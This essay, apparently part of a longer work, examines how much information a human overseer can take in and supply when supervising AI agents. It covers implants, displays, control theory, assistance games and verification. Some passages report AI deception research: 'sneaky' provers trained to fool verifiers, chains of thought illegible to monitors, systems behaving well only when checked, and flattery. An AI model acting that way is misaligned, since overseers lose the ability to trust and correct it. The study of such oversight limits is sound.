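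Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that managers may respond to the paradox by delaying better AI, by relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. For example, one system might be wrong on 0.5% of all cases, with nobody able to tell which. Another might make the same number of errors, but only on one known kind of case, which makes up a tenth of the total and on which it is wrong 5% of the time. With the first system, the employer in the example would have to pay $400 for every right answer. With the second, he would pay $40 for each right answer on that tenth, an average of about $4 across all cases, and the reviewer could leave the rest unread.

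## The view that the channel can be widened

Neither splitting the work nor choosing what to read makes the overseer process information any faster. Some engineers would rather speed her up, either by connecting her brain to a computer or by presenting an AI system's work in a form she can take in faster.

### Musk's case for brain implants

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain-computer interfaces. Its implant records the activity of neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the signals into commands. Zheng and Meister quote his 2018 explanation of why he wanted a faster link: "We have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers."

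In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Elon Musk put the average person's output at less than one bit per second. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens in a day. He treats a token as one bit, which is too low, but his answer is about right. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, according to a 2007 study by Matthias Mehl and colleagues. At five bits per word, the same figure used for typing, that is 80,000 bits a day, or 0.93 bits per second. But people spend most of the day asleep or silent, so the average is a poor guide to how fast they can communicate when they try.

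Musk's stronger point is that putting an idea into words takes work. A speaker has to guess what the listener has in mind, compress the idea into a few syllables, and hope that the listener reconstructs something similar. Musk concedes that this compression may be good for people because it forces them to decide what matters. He expects them to become wordier with a faster link, just as programs grew once computers had more memory, and an overseer is unlikely to want that from an AI or a colleague.

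He fears that even a friendly AI would lose patience with people because they communicate so slowly that, for the AI, "it's like talking to a tree". *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the peak rate of human communication at about 100 bits per second and that of computers at a trillion. He added that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment of people and machines, presumably because people could tell an AI more of what they want and correct it sooner.

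In 2024 Elon Musk expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. He admits today's devices are still far from the link he has in mind, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

### The reply that thought is the bottleneck

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and suggest he use a telephone instead. They argue that people take in information about as slowly as they act on it, so bypassing the fingers would gain little. They think Musk is misled by a common illusion. A person could have any of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all at once, but has them only one at a time. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the research, says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that neural engineering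 may never overcome this limit.

Their evidence comes from people using their eyes, hands and voices, so it can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the muscles. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, published in July 2026, leaves open the size of any such stream. But it argues that the term "bandwidth" conflates three quantities: the number of neural signals a device records, the number of brain states that software can tell apart, and the rate at which a person forms and confirms something she wants to express.

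Adding electrodes increases the first directly. It can also help with the others, because brain signals are noisy and software may need an enormous recording to reliably recover even a few tens of bits per second. Software that predicts the user's next word saves her some choices. As these gains run out, the rate depends increasingly on how fast she decides.

Confirmation takes time because much of what a device can detect is not yet a decision. A word may be active in someone's brain while she is still considering others, and she may prepare a movement and then cancel it. A device that reads more of these states gives her more to confirm or reject. If an overseer's implant approved a change as soon as it detected that she was about to approve it, she would lose the chance to reconsider.

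### How fast implants are now

The table gives the rates that people have reached with implants, with speech counted the same way as typing.

| Date | What the user does | Result | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tries to write by hand | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| 2023 | Tries to speak | 62 words a minute | about 5 |
| May 2024 | Moves a cursor | Neuralink's first participant | 8.0 |
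| October 2026 | Moves a cursor | Neuralink's record | 11.32 |

Zheng and Meister report the first two results, Neuralink (2024) the third, and CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) the last. Typing with an implant is still slow. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster of two participants typed 110 characters a minute, or about 1.8 bits per second, and got 1.6% of the words wrong. Accuracy and independence may matter more to implant users than speed. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with a paralysing disease who used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers present.

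The cursor records come from a test in which the user clicks on squares in a grid. If the grid had 900 squares, each correct click would count as log₂ 900 = 9.8 bits, so the record would amount to little more than one correct click a second. The screen shows the user which square to click, so the test measures how fast she can carry out a choice but not how fast she can work out what to choose, as an overseer must.

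According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink claims that its record of 11.32 bits per second beats most able-bodied people, who it says reach 8 to 10 with a mouse. CHIP cautions that the record is the company's own result and that other laboratories use different tasks. Even if the figure is accurate, the rate has risen by about 40% in nearly two and a half years, and a million bits per second would be about 88,000 times the current record. The results so far fit Zheng and Meister's prediction but don't prove it, because a device that reads the brain poorly would also be slow.

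Paradromics, a rival company, claims in *Think Fast* that its implant can transmit more than 200 bits per second. Its engineers played sequences of tones to sheep and used software to identify the tones from the animals' brain activity. This shows that the device can carry 200 bits per second out of a brain, but the engineers chose the tones, and the sheep didn't have to decide or express anything.

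### Movement and sensation

In Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, the company replies that deliberate choices are only a small part of what people do. It counts 14 groups of joints, gives each of them ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465 bits/s

The calculation treats every position as equally likely at every moment, much as counting 4.75 bits per letter treats every letter of English as equally likely. But an elbow can't move far in a tenth of a second. If each joint could only stay where it was or move one position either way, the total would fall to 14 × log₂ 3 × 10 = 222 bits per second. It would fall further because joints move together. The true figure could still be well above ten bits per second, as Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argued about the unconscious control of the body.

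Paradromics also describes an imaginary carnival game in which a player throws a basketball left if she sees a cat and right if she sees a dog. A paralysed player could have a computer name the animal, then say "left" and let a robot arm throw. She would convey the same one-bit choice but miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who want to move and feel again, even though Paradromics sells them. It has little bearing on oversight, because an overseer needs to know whether a change is safe and doesn't need to experience it.

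The records for implants measure output, but an overseer has more trouble taking information in than getting it out. Zheng and Meister point out that after decades of work on devices that stimulate the retinas of blind people with signals from a camera, the patients were still legally blind. Since then, most patients in a 2025 trial of a newer retinal implant, PRIMA, have regained some ability to read letters. But such a device restores part of an ordinary channel and does not widen it. Instead of stimulating the retina, Zheng and Meister would have a computer describe the important objects and people in speech, which requires only a few bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* leaves open whether anyone could write facts directly into a brain. Nobody has shown that an implant can help a person understand 600 lines of code faster than she could by reading them.

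### Displays

A screen can exploit the speed of early vision without surgery. Zheng and Meister explain that the brain's first visual area has about 10,000 modules that analyse small patches of the scene in parallel. A difference in colour or direction can therefore stand out anywhere on a page, whereas a reader has to read sentences one after another.

The psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade measured the difference in 1980 by having people look for a target among up to 30 coloured letters. When a single feature, such as blue colour, set the target apart, each additional letter added about 3 milliseconds to the search. When the target was a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, people had to combine colour and shape, and each additional letter added about 29 milliseconds. When there was no green T, each additional letter added about 67 milliseconds, because people had to search further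 before they could say so. An overseer who wants to confirm that nothing is wrong has to do this slowest kind of search.

A display helps if it turns the slow search into the fast one. Software can easily detect which of the agent's lines only rename a function, so it could show those in grey and the rest in red. A diagram could also link the file that sets the session length to the one that uses it, so the programmer would have less to hold in working memory.

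A visual summary can also hide errors, as Ryo's graph of the fly's legs would have hidden a shift of one frame. A display's designer has to decide beforehand which differences will be visible. With early vision alone, a person can find a red line among hundreds of grey ones but can't recognize that thirty days is too long for a bank's login session.

### Training models to write for a checker

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school mathematics problems. Their method has three steps, which they repeated over several rounds:

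1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including those that fooled it.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting solutions that merely look right. The researchers hoped that solutions clear enough for a small model would also be clear to a person in a hurry, so they gave human judges less than a minute for each one. As training went on, the judges became more accurate on the helpful solutions but less accurate on the sneaky ones, so a readable answer can still mislead.

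Training only for correct answers made the solutions harder to read. The judges made nearly twice as many errors on them as on those of a less heavily trained model. But the readable model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. A company that never checks the answers would do better with the less readable model. Training for readability also requires problems with known answers, which a company seldom has for the work it most wants to oversee.

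The loss of readability has since appeared in models that reason at length before they answer. In 2025 Arun Jose examined 14 of them in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. He found that rewarding models for correct answers often made their reasoning hard for people and AI monitors to follow, especially on difficult questions, though the final answers remained readable.

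*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the job between two models. One finds the answer, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it. This suits mathematics, where a proof is valid no matter how anyone found it. It is less suitable when the overseer wants to know why an agent acted as it did, because the rewritten account may not match the reasoning that led to the action.

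### What the programmer would gain

An implant that saved the programmer the one second it takes to press a button would shorten her twenty-minute review by less than 0.1%. It might help someone who has to stop a machine at once or who can't use their hands, but it would not add to what the programmer knows about the change.

The coloured display could save her much more time. If 580 of the 600 lines are renamings, she has 20 left to read, which takes about 40 seconds at the same pace. She still takes in about 20 bits per second, but far more of them are relevant to her decision.

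Readable output could improve her verdicts without saving her any time. Suppose that half the changes are faulty, and that she misjudges 30% of all changes when the agent's explanations are poor and 15% when they are good. By the same formula as before, each verdict then provides 0.39 bits of information about the quality of the change when the explanations are good, up from 0.12.

Both gains depend on software that selects or words the material before she sees it. If the software misclassifies the new thirty-day session length as a routine edit and prints it in grey, she is less likely to notice it than if she had read the plain file.

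## How much information an overseer must supply

Better displays and clearer explanations help an overseer learn more from what she reads, but she still sends little information back to the system, at most one bit for a yes-or-no verdict and a few dozen bits for a short instruction. People who want to split the work or ration attention assume that these small contributions can control a complex system if she makes them at the right points. Their critics think that control requires a steady stream of information, which nobody can supply at a machine's pace. Mathematicians and engineers have studied versions of this question since the 1950s.

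### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety compares the number of things that can go wrong with the number of responses available to whoever is in control. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* sums it up as "only variety can destroy variety". With variety measured in bits, the law is:

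V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses, and V(E) that of the outcomes that remain possible. K is the variety that passive protection absorbs without any response, as a thick wall evens out changes in temperature. Suppose that a website can break in eight ways (3 bits), each needing its own repair, and the person in charge knows only two repairs (1 bit). Without passive protection, at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety remain, which is four possible outcomes when she wants only one.

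*Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) relates the law of requisite variety to Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. An overseer who corrects an AI system is a slow channel of this kind.

*W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls the law a very simple theorem with profound consequences. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls it a limited tautology and says that many phenomena contradict it as a general law. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that two different disturbances lead to different outcomes if they get the same response, which is often false. When the programmer rejects a change to the website, the old version stays in place whichever of a hundred faults the change contained. Her one response blocks all hundred faults, although it also discards whatever was good in the change.

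Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment, even though it can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. Its advantage is that it can usually move again after a bad move. An overseer has the same advantage only where the company can undo the AI system's mistakes.

### One bit in, one bit out

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put an exact limit on what a controller gains by looking at the system. They compare open-loop control, in which the controller acts blindly, with closed-loop control, in which it observes the system first:

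ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the reduction in the system's entropy with observation, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without it. I(X;C) is the information the controller gathers about the system's state. Each bit it gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example works like a lamp with a single button that toggles it on and off. Someone in another room wants the lamp off but doesn't know its state, and both states are equally likely. Pressing the button without looking leaves her as uncertain as before, so ΔH_open is zero. If she looks first, she gains one bit and can make sure the lamp is off. With a separate "off" button she wouldn't need to look, because that button leads to the same state from either starting point. Likewise, the programmer can set the login session to thirty minutes without knowing what the agent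 had set it to.

The limit is most severe in unstable systems. If small errors grow by a factor of 2^λ at every step, the controller needs at least λ bits per step to stop them from growing. Errors that double at every step therefore require at least one bit per step for as long as the system runs. An agent that took 100 actions per second, and whose misunderstandings doubled with each action, would need at least 100 bits of correction per second, about ten times what a person can supply.

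Whether agents behave like this is an empirical question. An agent that runs tests and fixes its own mistakes may shrink many errors without an overseer's help. But the long runs of reasonable decisions that Foster described are closer to the unstable case.

### The Alignment Bottleneck

The preprint *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies similar reasoning to training an AI system on human feedback. It treats the person as a channel with two stages, in which she first turns what she wants into a judgement and then expresses it as feedback, such as a rating. Information is lost at each stage, so the stage that can carry less information limits how much the system can learn about what she wants.

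Cao then imagines M possible things she could want. If a wrong guess counts as a complete failure and a right one as a complete success, the error rate has a floor:

error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

C is the channel's capacity in bits. Some examples:

- With 1,024 possible targets and 4 bits of feedback, the system fails at least 1 − 5/10 = 50% of the time.
- With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ targets and 4 bits, it fails at least 99.5% of the time.
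- To get the error rate down to 10% with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ targets, the channel would need a capacity of at least 899 bits.

The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot by itself lower the floor. Once a model has learned everything the feedback reveals about what people want, further training fits the quirks of the feedback instead. Cao suggests this may help explain why models flatter their users.

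The proof assumes that all M targets are equally likely beforehand, that they are too far apart for a near miss to earn credit, and that the system receives only one piece of feedback about each target. Extra labels therefore give the system information about other targets, not more information about the same one. A person who could answer 250 questions about the same target, with each answer adding 4 new bits, could convey all 1,000 bits. Cao leaves measuring real people's capacity to future work.

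A person making deliberate choices at ten bits per second could supply a thousand bits in 100 seconds. She could also supply information through comparisons, by saying which of two answers is better. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) counts each comparison as one to two bits and derives a minimum number of comparisons, which grows in proportion to the gap between the distinctions an AI can make and those a person can make. If the AI's distinctions take 1,000 bits to describe and the person's take 100, the minimum at two bits per comparison is 900 ÷ 2 = 450 comparisons, plus some more for accuracy. At half a minute each, 450 comparisons take less than four hours. The prediction holds only if the theory's abstract description fits real people and models, but it suggests that a person could supply a specification of this size once, though not for every action.

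### Starting from a good guess

The case for a few bits starts by rejecting Cao's assumption that all targets are equally likely. Picking one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely specifications takes 1,000 bits. But a system that has learned a lot about people may start out thinking some specifications far more likely than others. If it gives the right one a probability of q, the overseer needs to supply about −log₂ q bits:

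| Probability the system gives the right specification | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 4 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 |
| 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

Four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify an outcome with a probability of 1/16 if each answer halves the remaining possibilities. The electrician's assistant likewise needed fewer bits once she knew which room he was in.

A few bits can also have large effects. A 50-bit password can open an account that holds millions of bits, because someone built the lock beforehand. "Translate this into French" has 26 characters, or about 26 bits, and a trained model responds with a skill it learned from enormous amounts of text. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's limit, which applies to the uncertainty a controller removes, not to the size of the effects.

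### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this idea as what is now called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot has to infer this from what she does. Both know in advance how likely each possible goal is.

In their example, the goal is to make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips:

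- If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. The total is 47.84.
- If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that she values them about equally. It makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

She gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. Her choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits, but it determines what the robot does with up to 100 items. Her choice can do this because the robot asks why she would make one of each, much as the listener in the game with two faces asked why the speaker had said "glasses". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves such games exactly for a class of problems in which a single step resolves all the robot's uncertainty.

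These games are tiny compared with the one in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which is based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. An assistant helped a person build a house without seeing the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so specifying one would take about 1,330 bits if all were equally likely. A simulated person placed or removed 245 blocks when working alone and 179 with the assistant's help, and the pair completed slightly more of the house. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

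A saving of 27% does not show that a person can steer the assistant with a few bits of information, because the person still did most of the building. Individual corrections are better evidence that this is possible. When the assistant had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

The assistant also needed an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues tried one simulated person that had learned only to maximise the reward, and it finished 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. An assistant that models people as this efficient may misinterpret the actions of someone who is just slow or changes her mind. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that planned ahead but also imitated recordings of real players.

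### How little feedback changes a model

Researchers have known for several years that a small amount of data can change a language model's behaviour a lot. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, cite a 2023 result in which 1,000 examples turned a model trained only on text into one that followed instructions well. If each example ran to 200 words, the full set contained about a million bits. In 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reported that a single example could match thousands when a model learned by trial and error and a program checked its answers. The researchers concluded that the base model could already reason and that training had only brought out this ability.

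The change to the model can be just as small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted only 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in a model with about eight billion, and it then solved 91% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. But 208 bits is only the size of the final adjustment, which training found by having the model attempt problems whose answers were already known.

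Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a more general measure, task complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use a particular model. Nobody can compute it exactly, so they look for short programs that reach the score, and the length of any such program is an upper limit. A few kilobytes were often enough for mathematics, translation and following instructions. Three kilobytes is 24,000 bits, which a person acting at ten bits per second could produce in forty minutes.

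These figures include only the finished program, not the work of finding it. The short programs also depend on earlier training, which had already put much of the missing information in the model. Models trained only on text often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while those with further training needed programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring how much information people supply. It describes training a Google model on choices between pairs of answers. The algorithm tracks how uncertain it is about which answers people prefer, and uses this to decide which pairs to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. Each choice supplies at most one bit, so the choices it used contain at most 2.5 kilobytes of information.

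Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which much more preference data brought only insignificant gains. This fits Cao's explanation that human feedback can carry only so much information, but the tenfold reduction in data that Asghari and colleagues achieved suggests that poorly chosen questions were part of the problem. They also extrapolate that a million choices collected with their method would be as useful as a billion. In their experiments, a larger AI model stood in for people, making all the choices and judging the results. The model doesn't get tired, and its choices can't show whether real people's answers contain enough information about what they want.

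### Who supplies the other bits

A few bits from an overseer can be enough without violating the limits on control, because the system can get the rest of the information elsewhere. If a system picks the right specification out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ after receiving four bits from its overseer, the other 996 bits came from sources such as the text it learned from, its developers, or earlier feedback. Ashby's law and Touchette and Lloyd's limit still apply to the overseer's own contribution, so with four bits she can choose among no more than about sixteen equally likely options.

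Correcting a system's wrong starting assumptions may still take little information. The instruction "Log customers out after thirty minutes" has 38 characters, or about 38 bits at one bit per character. But the programmer sends it only if she realises that the agent's assumption is different, and finding that out takes much more information than the correction does.

To be 95% confident that an agent misreads its instructions in fewer than one task in a hundred, an overseer would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen tasks and find no misreadings. She would also have to be able to recognise a misreading when she saw one. If one task in a hundred is misread, her 300 verdicts carry only about 24 bits of information in total, but the reading takes 100 hours at twenty minutes per task.

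This kind of check can also go out of date. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, an online discussion, includes the argument that instructions in human language are far more compact than formulas because they point to concepts a model already has. A participant warns that further training for reward can make the model's use of language drift. The same 38 characters might then mean something slightly different, and the overseer would have to test them again.

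### A measurement that would decide

An experiment could settle much of this by changing the measure of task complexity to count the overseer's contribution instead of the length of the finished program. Researchers would give people and an AI system tasks for which independent experts know the right result. They would record every instruction, answer and correction the overseer supplies, convert these into bits, and note how long the overseer spends reading. They would then find the smallest contribution needed to reach a fixed standard on new cases, and repeat the measurement with tasks that take an hour, a day and a week.

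If the number of bits the overseer must supply stayed roughly the same as tasks grew longer, a few well-placed judgements would be enough to steer the system. If it grew in proportion to the length of the task, she would have to supply information continually, and faster systems would eventually need it faster than she could provide it. Researchers would also have to include tasks on which the system's usual assumption is wrong, and not tell the overseer which ones they are. For example, a thirty-day login session needs no correction on a recipe site, so an experiment with only such sites would make it look as if she had to supply almost no information.

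## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

An overseer can steer an AI system with a few well-placed judgements only if she can tell good work from bad. She has time for this only if checking the work takes much less effort than doing it. Many plans for overseeing AI assume it does, but the evidence differs greatly between mathematics, programming and research.

### A puzzle that is quick to check

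A person has the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 92, and must choose some that add up to 200. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible selections, and she may try dozens before she finds one that works. If someone tells her that the answer is 14, 41, 66 and 79, she can confirm it with three additions. With thirty numbers there are more than a billion selections, but checking an answer never takes more than 29 additions.

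Paul Christiano relied on the same asymmetry in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), where he argued that verifying work is much easier than generating it in nearly every field of research and development. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people could not tell whether an AI system's ideas for making AI safe would work. If Christiano is right, people could leave much of the research to AI systems and judge the results themselves.

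The puzzle is easy to check only when the claim is that an answer exists. If someone says that no selection adds up to a certain total, he has no short list of numbers to show, and the checker may have to go through every selection. An overseer often faces this second kind of claim. She can quickly confirm that the line with the thirty-day session is a fault once someone shows it to her, but to confirm that the change contains no fault, she has to consider all 600 lines.

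Checking can also be much easier than doing and still be too slow. Suppose a mathematician needs 1,000 hours to solve a problem and 50 hours to check a solution. If an AI system solves such problems in three hours, she takes almost seventeen times as long to check each solution as the system takes to produce it.

### When people hand work to others

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubts that people can safely hand over work they could not do themselves. Under his essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), a reader called Jonathan Paulson objected that most office jobs consist of such work. He thought this succeeds because people can often be confident that work is right without being able to do it. Wentworth replied that in most common cases, something else explains the success:

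- The buyer could have done the work herself, like a software manager who used to be a programmer.
- She is buying a standard product, such as a simple will, so she needs little original thought from the seller.
- She does not need the real result, only something that looks right to people who are not experts.

Paulson pointed out that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone and the head of Boeing could not design an airliner. Wentworth answered that a leader needs to be able to do any single piece of the work, not all of it at once. He guessed that Steve Jobs could do this at Apple, and that Boeing's planes are probably far worse than they could be. His point about Boeing seems weak, because an airliner that carries its passengers safely meets the standard most buyers care about.

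Another reader, DirectedEvolution, attributed the difference to how visible success is. The Apollo 11 mission was hard to engineer, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine with all his money, because nobody in his day had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Wentworth mostly agreed. He had claimed only that problems arise by default, and he thinks people get better at outsourcing research as they understand the subject better themselves.

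His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app to track customers. The uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he had been unable to tell a competent developer from a poor one. An overseer has a worse problem if the faults do not show in use. If the company publishes the agent's change, customers will stop complaining that the website logs them out, and the change will look like a success. Using the site for an afternoon would not reveal what happens when someone steals a customer's laptop.

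### Judging the source instead of the work

People who can't judge a piece of work sometimes judge its source instead. A patient rarely knows whether a prescription is right, but knows that the doctor passed medical exams and has treated many people. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating AI research directly and evaluating how it was produced, and notes that most real evaluations do both.

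Researchers can judge the process behind an AI system's output by testing the system on tasks they can check and inferring how it will behave on the rest. This inference fails if the system deliberately behaves well only where it expects people to check, so Carlsmith considers it especially important to detect and prevent this. Researchers can also examine the system's internal workings. Judging the output itself has limits too. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine AI help enabling ordinary online workers to evaluate new work in string theory.

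He expects some outputs to be much easier to judge than others. The easiest are those judged only by whether a number went up. Ordinary science and mathematics come next, because people can rely on experiments and proofs. Conceptual work such as philosophy is the hardest, because people can only think about whether an argument is right, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

### Mathematics

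Mathematicians can now check some proofs without reading them. They write a theorem and its proof as code in Lean, a programming language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because Lean can't check whether they mean what she thinks they mean. For example, "Every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because no such numbers exist. A faulty definition can make an impressive theorem hold for the same trivial reason. She also has to confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and contains no steps marked as unfinished.

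The time saved can be large. Suppose the statement and definitions take 50 lines and the proof takes 50,000. At the programmer's pace of 600 lines in twenty minutes, the proof would take about 28 hours to read, and the statement and definitions less than two minutes. Definitions deserve slower reading, but even an hour on them would be a small fraction of the time needed to read the proof.

OpenAI tested this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They cover 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result.

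By late November, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts had a proof in Lean, which a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by hand. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts.

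Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. The writing makes these results harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Infobae also quotes a mathematician who found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

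OpenAI's own judgement of a proof is less reliable than a check in Lean. In February 2026 the company attempted the ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, a proof it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

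A Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the argument into Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

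Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. OpenAI says the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. At one step, the bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers say the Lean code is no evidence that the paper is right, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

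Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text into Lean faithfully. In general, the task is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is already impossible. But this is a worst-case result, and a person may still be able to check a particular translation.

The mismatch does no harm to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true. But mathematicians also want to learn from the argument, and the argument they can read is not the one Lean checked. The programmer is in a similar position if software tests the agent's code but she learns what the code does from the agent's summary.

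### Code

Few companies have a complete statement of what their software should do, so programmers rely on tests, which run the code on chosen cases and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are as quick as Lean, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. A test that checks whether a customer is still logged in after ten minutes will pass whether the session lasts thirty minutes or thirty days.

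METR has measured how much the tests miss by asking whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passed. In a 2025 study, it gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. The code that passed would have needed an average of 26 minutes more human work, mostly to fix missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code.

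METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this on a larger scale. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems graded by automated tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor quality, damage to other code, and failure to do what the task required.

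The maintainers were not perfectly reliable either. METR showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. The estimate of one half accounts for this strictness. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a maintainer would still have to read their code to find out.

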